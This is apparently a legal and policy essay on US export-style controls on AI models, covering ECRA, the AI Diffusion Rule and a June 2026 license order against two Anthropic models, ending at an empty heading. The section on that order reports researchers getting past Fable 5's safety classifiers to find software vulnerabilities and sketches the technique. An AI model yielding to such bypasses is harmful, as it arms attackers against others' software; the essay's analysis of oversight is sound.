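# Democratic Oversight of Export-Style Controls on AI Models

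## What export-style controls on AI models are and why oversight is hard

An export control is a law or order that forbids people to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without the government's permission. Governments created these controls for weapons and for civilian products with military uses. Since 2025 the United States has extended them to artificial intelligence models. Under an export-style control, a developer needs permission before a model, its weights or access to it reaches foreign persons or places. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has both the weights and the model's architecture can run the model. "Export-style" is a safer term than "export" because some of the transfers never cross a border.

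The executive branch has unusual freedom to impose these controls quickly, and sometimes in private, on a technology that people use to write, study and do business. It is hard for legislatures, courts and outside reviewers to check that power without destroying its usefulness.

### How an export control works

In the United States, the president's power to control exports comes from Congress. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) dates the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. After the Second World War, Congress kept renewing the authority, but with expiration dates, so that it had to revisit the subject. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), now the main statute on civilian items with military uses, has no expiration date. The president acts under it mostly through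 the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The EAR centers on the Commerce Control List, a catalog of items with a code for each entry. An exporter compares its product with the list, then works out where the product is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If these facts mean it needs a license and no published exception fits, the exporter applies for one. BIS may consult other departments, Defense in particular, before it grants the license, grants it with conditions or refuses it. BIS often announces in advance a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial" for a class of applicants.

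A control can also depend on how an item is used. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule covers advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The same chip in the same data center may need no license if it serves other customers.

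Two other devices matter for AI. BIS treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export." A company in California may therefore need a license before one of its own engineers can open a file. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a specified export. The letter does not change the public list, so competitors, customers and members of Congress may not know about it unless someone discloses it.

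Published rules can also take effect quickly. US agencies normally take public comment before they make a rule, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites a section of ECRA that lets the bureau issue a final rule without that step. The bureau filed the November 2026 chip rule for public inspection on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday.

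### Weights, hosted access and outputs

A government that wants to keep a model's abilities from someone abroad can restrict the model's weights, access to the model, or the individual answers it produces. The choice determines who must comply and how anyone could check whether they did.

Of the things export-style controls can cover, model weights are the most like ordinary goods, because they are a file that a sender transfers to a recipient. The recipient can then run the model without the developer's restrictions, retrain it for other purposes or study it to build a competitor.

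Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. But a control on hosted access affects every foreign customer at once. The provider can comply only if it knows who its users are and where they are, and users can lie about both.

Some of a model's outputs, meaning the text, code or designs it returns to a request, already fall under export law, whether or not a control covers the model itself. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules define controlled information by its content, so a missile schematic counts whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. The article describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR),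 the State Department's rules for military items. They asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that probably qualified as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. Nobody built the items to check whether the answers were right, so the test provides little evidence of how useful they would be to an adversary.

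It is not obvious who the exporter is when a model gives controlled technical information to a foreign user. Just Security identifies it as the company that developed the model and gave the user access, at least where one company does both. Civil liability is strict, and a user who tricks the model does not automatically excuse the developer. The EAR exclude "published" information, but an answer to one person's prompt is not publication to the world, and a model may combine scattered public facts into something no source contained. Classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours, but a model has to answer at once, without reliable information about the user's nationality. Controls on outputs are therefore the hardest for an overseer to audit, because compliance depends on a vast number of small judgments that nobody records as export decisions.

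### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the first US control on model weights on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned advanced chips but also added model weights to the control list. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the restriction on weights "first-of-its-kind".

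The new entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). That was about ten times the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The entry left out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The rule also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open-weight model already published (BIS, 2025), so each stronger open-weight release would have shrunk the set of controlled models.

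Exporters needed a license to send weights above the threshold to any country, unless an exception applied. The main exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, if they kept the weights in secure facilities. Everyone else faced a presumption of denial. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for chips, but for weights, a company from India or Poland faced the same presumption as one from China. The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the data center that trained them used controlled US hardware.

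In its conditions for approved foreign data centers, BIS wrote that it did not prohibit access to hosted models through a programming interface, and that it would prohibit it only if it placed equivalent limits on computers in the United States.

Companies had to comply by May 15, 2025, which was also the deadline for public comment. Two days earlier, the new administration abandoned the rule in a press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The administration told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. One version of the release said that the department had "announced" a rescission, and another said that it had "initiated" one. The difference mattered because a press release does not repeal a regulation. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office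 of Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that had to be submitted to Congress.

The replacement was slow. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In June the government used export controls against two Anthropic models. In December, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reported that BIS had formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. For at least a year, then, a company would have found a binding license requirement for weights in the regulations but not in the press release.

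### What a control puts at risk

Export-style controls on AI models can restrict speech because people publish code, data and weights. The Diffusion Rule did not require a university group to get a license before posting a model online for anyone to download. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said the rule did not "in any way inhibit" publication of open weights. Without that exemption, the group would have to ask an official for permission before publishing.

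Export controls hinder research mainly through the rule on deemed exports, under which sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. AI laboratories employ many foreign scientists, and their internal models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. If a foreign scientist at a US laboratory asks such a model a technical question and the answer contains controlled information, the laboratory may have made an unlicensed export. Preventing this is a burden, but Just Security points out that universities and defense contractors already manage the same risk with access logs, staff screening and training.

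The effect on competition is easiest to see in the chip half of the Diffusion Rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the position of the cloud company Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. The rule would have let a company like Oracle keep no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country. With models, the worry is that US developers must weaken their products while Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot offer similar abilities without comparable limits. This is a question of foreign availability, the legal term for whether buyers can get the restricted capability from a source the control does not reach. Where they can, domestic firms lose business and security improves little.

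The Diffusion Rule left Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania out of the first tier, although all four had strongly backed US security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CSIS expected them to resent this. It also warned that middle-tier countries might build their own AI systems on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, to avoid depending on Washington. When BIS dropped the rule, it cited damage to relations with "dozens of countries" as one reason.

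### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials may sometimes have good reason to act before consulting. The preamble to the Diffusion Rule relied on US intelligence assessments that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. If a particular model has such an ability, delay can do serious harm. Model weights can be sent abroad without passing through a port, where customs officers could stop a physical shipment. *Public Safety*, a study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, says that the public release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed". It adds that the safeguards a provider can apply to hosted access do not work reliably once outsiders hold the weights.

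Blocking a harmless transfer is therefore a less serious mistake than waiting too long to block a dangerous one. Officials can lift a block the next month, after some harm to the company and its customers, but they can't undo a dangerous transfer. A public comment period makes this worse because anyone who wants the weights can see how long they have to get them.

A separate reason for secrecy is that defending a control in public may require officials to explain what a model can do and how someone got it to do it, which others could use as instructions until the weakness is fixed. The Law Reform Institute faced this problem on a small scale. It published its finding that every model had failed, but withheld the categories of equipment it had tested to avoid "providing a roadmap" around the rules. Since even a private group trying to draw attention to the danger withheld some of its evidence,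 it is hard to dismiss the government's similar argument as a mere excuse.

The strength of the case depends on what the control covers. It is strongest for weights that are about to leave a developer's hands. It is weaker for hosted access, which a provider can suspend and later restore, although answers already delivered, like leaked files, cannot be recovered. It is weakest for standing rules that bind a whole industry. BIS acknowledged this in January 2025, when it gave companies four months to comply and cited ECRA's requirement that rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely." Reasons for secrecy also expire, usually when the developer fixes the weakness. And a good reason to withhold a detail from the public does not by itself justify withholding it from a judge or legislator authorized to see secret material.

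### What overseers need to know

Three kinds of institution can check an export-style control: the legislature that granted the power, the courts, and independent bodies such as auditors or expert reviewers. Each depends on information that the executive holds.

A legislature must first learn that a control exists, which is simple for a published rule and much harder for a private letter. It then needs the text and the reasons. After some months, it also needs to know which transfers the control stopped, what it cost, and whether foreign users turned to other suppliers. Without that information, members can debate the idea of a control but not how well it works, and if the statute has no expiration date, nothing forces them to ask.

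Courts can act only when someone with a legal injury sues, and they need a decision to review and a record of the reasons for it. The recipient of an "is informed" letter has the letter, but perhaps not the evidence behind it, and may hesitate to sue the agency that will decide its next license application. A foreign researcher who loses access to a model may never find out that a government decision was the cause.

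An independent body needs access to secret evidence and the skill to test it. Even the Law Reform Institute's modest experiment required a specialist who had done this kind of classification work for the State Department. Reviewers who see only the agency's own summary can confirm that officials followed the procedure, but they cannot tell whether the model was dangerous or whether a narrower control would have worked as well.

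Even a published rule may not show whose reasoning is behind it. When BIS (2026) announced the November chip rule, it said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. To learn why the rule took the form it did, an overseer would have to question those offices as well as BIS.

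## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that before this order, the government had never enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Most of the decisions were communicated privately between a few officials and Anthropic.

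### The executive order and the release

In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement started a debate in Washington over whether the government should examine such models before their public release. On June 2, President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Some of those involved wanted to make the review mandatory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI adviser, with keeping the review voluntary and short. The order also disclaimed any "mandatory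 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Its text was open to public criticism, and it did not require companies to do anything.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9, while officials were still writing the framework. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

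Anthropic made the decision to release the model, but the government had seen it first. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers before the launch. Together they spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic had warned that people would probably find narrower ones.

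### The letter of June 12

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Sacks said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its June 12 statement.

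At 5:21 that Friday evening, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to any foreign person in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic employees in the United States unless they were citizens or permanent residents.

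The requirement took effect at once. Although the order was about foreigners, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours, including American customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warned that such controls could exclude some of the people best placed to fix the problem.

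The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis, so outside lawyers had to guess which powers it had used. A few days into the shutdown, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed to the department's power to send private letters about exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick had in fact cited a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies and a provision of the EAR on exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. Whether either one authorizes a worldwide ban on access is a separate question. But in the first days, anyone outside the company who wanted to object had to do so without knowing the order's legal basis.

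Anthropic complied with the order but objected publicly. The government sent Anthropic's users abroad nothing they could contest, although one customer with employees in Canada sued before the end of the month.

### What each side said about the evidence

The fullest public account of the government's reasons came from Sacks, who had left the White House. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In Sacks's account, the letter was a last resort.

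Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic "out of our building". Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and the two were still fighting over the label in court. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. None of this shows that the letter was a punishment, but outsiders couldn't rule that out because the government kept its reasons private.

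Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would more or less stop new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

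By June 30 Anthropic had tested its claim. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact Anthropic had not mentioned on June 12. Every other model Anthropic tested could write that code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

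If these results are right, the control did little to protect against the reported technique, because foreigners could get the same help from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it had a commercial interest in restoring its product, and the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported. An official could reasonably have worried about what else the technique might unlock, since Fable's safeguards restricted access to the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had unlocked only requests within that margin. An outsider would need the government's own technical assessment to choose between these views, and officials did not release one with the letter.

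### How the control ended

Lutnick partly lifted the control in a second letter on June 26. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he listed the partners in an annex. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The public learned of the letter from the news outlet Semafor.

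The letter left Fable 5 under the license requirement, so for four days the public could not use it, while selected organizations could use the other version, which had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted those organizations, but it meant Lutnick was now deciding which American organizations could use an American product.

On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. With the classifier, Fable 5 would also refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Lutnick announced the Fable 5 decision on social media and credited coordination with the company and others in government, according to GovConWire. Anthropic provided the detailed public explanation.

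In the same post, Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notifying it quickly of serious jailbreaks, and setting aside computing power for government research. Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not say whether the government had demanded any of them in return for lifting the control.

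Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Access to Mythos 5 expanded more slowly. The license requirement no longer applied, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which additional domestic and foreign partners could use the model.

### The July hearing

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, appeared at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. S&P Global (2026) reports that some members objected to policy made by private letter, and that Kessler told the committee the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. Commerce can impose a license requirement through an "is informed" letter without approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, even though those departments review companies' applications for the required licenses.

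Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

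CAISI's view on June 12 is therefore the most important missing evidence. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That fits poorly with a decision to block the model because its safeguards had failed, though it does not prove a contradiction, since Anthropic did not date the tests and strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. But the head of the bureau responsible for export controls could not, or would not, explain the technical case for the most far-reaching letter the department had sent about an AI model.

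Kessler suggested that the secrecy was temporary. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he described the controls as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. Asked whether the administration would establish public rules for the industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen."

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

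By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had also changed a release to accommodate the government. On June 26, the day of the Mythos exemption, it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. OpenAI called the limit temporary. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

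Overseers had even less to examine in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's. OpenAI accepted what it described as a request, so there was no order for a court to review and no stated finding for a committee to question. The case also weakened the theory that the government was simply pursuing a grudge against Anthropic, as Lee (2026) observed at the time in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

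The voluntary framework was supposed to formalize such arrangements. A White House official said in early August that it had been ready by the deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. The officials did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026).

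Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would carry out the review, so no single agency would be accountable for the result. Companies that were not briefed knew even less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry in the industry that these companies would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

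In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. On September 1 it sued four agencies to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

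The refusal letter, dated October 30, came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, and that the government released none of them. The framework itself is seven pages long. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", although The Next Web had reported in August that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it after that report, or the report may have been wrong. The government identified only one record on legal authority, a draft executive order from May, and withheld that too.

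The other 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to access a model before its release. They run from June 25 to September 17. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, which is one of its reasons for withholding them. Even without the names, the index shows that officials were approving individual customers all summer.

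### Does this amount to licensing?

By the end of June, several writers thought that the United States had a licensing system, in which a developer may not release a model until the government agrees. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, had predicted that the June 2 order would lead to involuntary preapproval. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the Fable shutdown and the limited release of GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

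Adam Conner makes the fullest version of the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Every developer also saw what happened to Anthropic, so even a polite request now carries a threat. Kessler came close to saying so when a member of the House committee asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that developers had now learned of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its maker ignores the process in the June 2 order.

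Conner accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the amount of unsupervised discretion involved. Under secret rules, he writes, an administration could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's without anyone knowing. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the online journal Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

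The case against the licensing reading starts with the disclaimer in the June 2 order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes the disclaimer to rule out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI, though it adds that the order builds the testing system a mandatory regime would need. The administration has kept to the same position. In October the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whose office signed the refusal letter, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). The practice also differs from ordinary licensing in that open models need no review and both restrictions ended within three weeks.

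Critics of the administration also object that "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June 2 order as one more example of government by broad executive discretion. A licensing law would normally give applicants published criteria and a way to contest a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* combines the two views and calls the arrangement the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after the release.

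Conner overstates the point in calling the June 12 letter a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. The disclaimer limits only what its own section of the order authorizes, and Lutnick relied on a separate law, ECRA. But this also makes the disclaimer a weak safeguard, because officials could still require licenses under another law, as they did ten days after the order.

The best test would be a case in which a leading developer skipped the review, released a powerful model and faced no consequences. Without such a case, other companies have to rely on Kessler's warning and Anthropic's experience. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the release but still lost the model three days after launch.

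## What powers a legislature has delegated, and where they end

Lutnick based the June 12 letter on powers that Congress granted in general terms in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Those powers fairly clearly cover model weights and services to a few dangerous kinds of customer. They cover ordinary hosted access only if they are read in a way that departs from BIS's past advice.

### General powers over exports

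ECRA is a chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Section 4812 directs the president to control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items (commodities, software or technology) under US jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, almost every item located in the United States is subject to the rules, so a model on an American server is under BIS's jurisdiction even if no control list names it. Jurisdiction does not oblige the company to do anything until BIS imposes a license requirement, which applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers the model.

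Section 4813 of the U.S. Code sets out how officials may carry out export controls. Paragraph (15) lets them tell people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license, which is the statutory basis for the "is informed" letter. Paragraph (16) allows "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", as long as no other law prohibits it. These paragraphs give officials a wide choice of methods, but only for carrying out controls that ECRA allows, and neither paragraph changes what counts as an export.

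Section 4812 also covers what US persons, including companies, do in relation to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", even if nothing is exported. Until Congress widened that last phrase in 2022, it covered only military intelligence services. BIS could use this power to stop a US company from running a model for a Chinese intelligence agency. This is the strongest legal basis for restricting hosted access, but it would not justify cutting off a hospital in Toronto.

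Congress also wrote limits into ECRA, most of them loose. Section 4811 permits controls "only to the extent necessary" to keep exports from adding significantly to another country's military potential, or to further US foreign policy significantly. Officials must first give "full consideration" to the economic impact. The section also states that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere. Its last paragraph lets officials use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Taken literally, this would require every control to promote military superiority, American technological leadership and transparency at once. A court would more likely treat the objectives as aims for officials to balance.

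Section 4813(b) sets a firmer limit by barring Commerce from using ECRA to control items protected by the exemptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions statute. Section 4817 repeats the bar for emerging technologies. One IEEPA exemption covers "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mistakenly treats it as a limit that export controls lack. The customer that sued over the June letter has argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify for this exemption. That is uncertain, because the exemption excludes some information that the government controls for security reasons, and a working model is unlike the books, films and news feeds that Congress gave as examples.

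### Emerging technologies and interim controls

Congress wrote section 4817 of the U.S. Code, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, for technologies that matter to national security but do not yet appear on a control list. Under it, the president sets up a continuing process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies "essential to the national security". The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls work. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

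Commerce then sets controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which describes this process. It may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay summarize the provision as a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Both omit the condition that agencies must first identify the technology, and neither reports that agencies had done so for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

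Kessler testified that the law did not require an interagency review, but whether he was right depends on which authority Commerce used. The military-intelligence rule, Lutnick's other authority, does not require one. Under section 4817, Kessler was right only if agencies had already identified the technology through an earlier process.

The government's best answer is that Congress expected Commerce to act before the slow process finished. An interim control that had to wait for public comment would be little use in an emergency, and Congress gave an individual notice as an example of such a control. BIS had also asked the public in November 2018 whether it should treat AI as an emerging technology. But asking about a field as broad as AI does not identify a technology within it. "Interim" can also refer to the period between identifying a technology and publishing a final regulation, and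 that reading leaves no phrase in the section redundant.

Even for a properly identified technology, a worldwide ban would fit the section poorly. When Commerce sets the level of a control, it must consider which countries already face export restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what. Congress also evidently saw less need for licenses where a company generally offers a finished product to its customers, since it allowed Commerce to require them but did not oblige it to.

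### The military-intelligence rule

The other authority was section 744.22 of the EAR, printed in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau notify a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence work in countries including China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea, or the organizations that do this work. Those organizations are the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU.

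Commerce could defend the June letter's worldwide reach as a guard against diversion, since a GRU officer can open an account in France under a false name and Anthropic admitted that it could not check nationality in real time. But the officer could just as easily pretend to be American, and the letter did not restrict Americans. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of diversion some basis. It is also odd to describe all future use by everyone who is not American as "specific exports."

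The rule also made it hard for an innocent user to get a license. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, on the assumption that the applicant wants to supply a hostile intelligence service. The hospital in Toronto would have faced that presumption.

BIS, rather than Congress, set the rule's detailed boundaries, beginning with its interim final rule *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). The bureau could therefore add countries or broaden the definitions without asking Congress, as long as it stayed within ECRA.

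### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Paris sends a prompt to a model in the United States, the provider's server sends back an answer, but the weights stay in the United States. The U.S. Code defines an export to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing "technology or source code" to a foreign person inside the country. To treat the Paris user's access as an export, Commerce must show that a controlled item crossed the border. If the user is a French student in Boston, it must show that the provider released technology or source code.

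Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or receives them orally or in writing. The Harvard essay argues that a Fable user sees none of the model's weights, architecture or code. It adds that BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that Congress wrote only that an export "includes" these cases, which leaves room for others. It could also argue that a person conversing with a model has more than potential access, but the conversation reveals only the model's answers.

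Commerce would therefore do better to argue that the model's answer is controlled technology. ECRA defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Rozenshtein suggests that this could cover answers that help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR say "required" instead of "necessary", and that the letter did not name any item that the models' answers would help someone make or use. Most answers, such as a recipe or a summary of a tax form, would fall outside either definition. Commerce would then have to justify a ban on all access as a preventive measure, on the ground that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

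#### Object code

Programmers write source code, and computers run object code, a version that people cannot easily read. The EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The Harvard essay argues by analogy that if a foreigner in the United States can receive a complete program in object code without a license, it is hard to see why merely using a model should require one.

The government can point out that the exclusion applies only inside the United States, and that sending object code to Paris is an ordinary export. It can add that BIS classified model weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, which was still in the regulations in June, although the Harvard essay treats it as rescinded. The object-code argument therefore helps the student in Boston more than the user in Paris, who can argue more simply that only an answer crossed the border.

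#### BIS's cloud-computing opinions

BIS's letters to companies are the strongest evidence against treating access as an export. BIS (2009) advised that selling computing power over the internet is a service outside the EAR, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". The provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. According to DeButts (2014), BIS advised in 2011 that a foreign technician who maintains cloud servers does not receive a deemed export of the customers' data on them. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the 2009 reasoning to finished programs. There is "no export of software" if foreign customers use a program on a US server without downloading it.

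Commerce can fairly answer that none of these letters concerned anything like Fable 5. The company in 2009 rented out computing power and could not see what its customers ran on it, whereas an AI provider supplies the expertise in its model's answers. BIS warned in that opinion that different facts might bring different obligations. It also said it could restrict even a service outside the EAR if the provider knew the service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. In 2014 it added that "there may be export of technology in this context". These caveats leave BIS free to treat AI models differently, but they do not explain why access to one is an export.

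BIS has also continued to act as if it needed another way to control remote access. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November chip rule narrows the old position without fully reversing it. An earlier chip rule in the Federal Register required recipients of some chips bound for China to screen out unauthorized remote users. Both rules regulate access through the sale of the hardware, although BIS could have written a simpler rule if it were confident that access was already an export.

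#### Software keys

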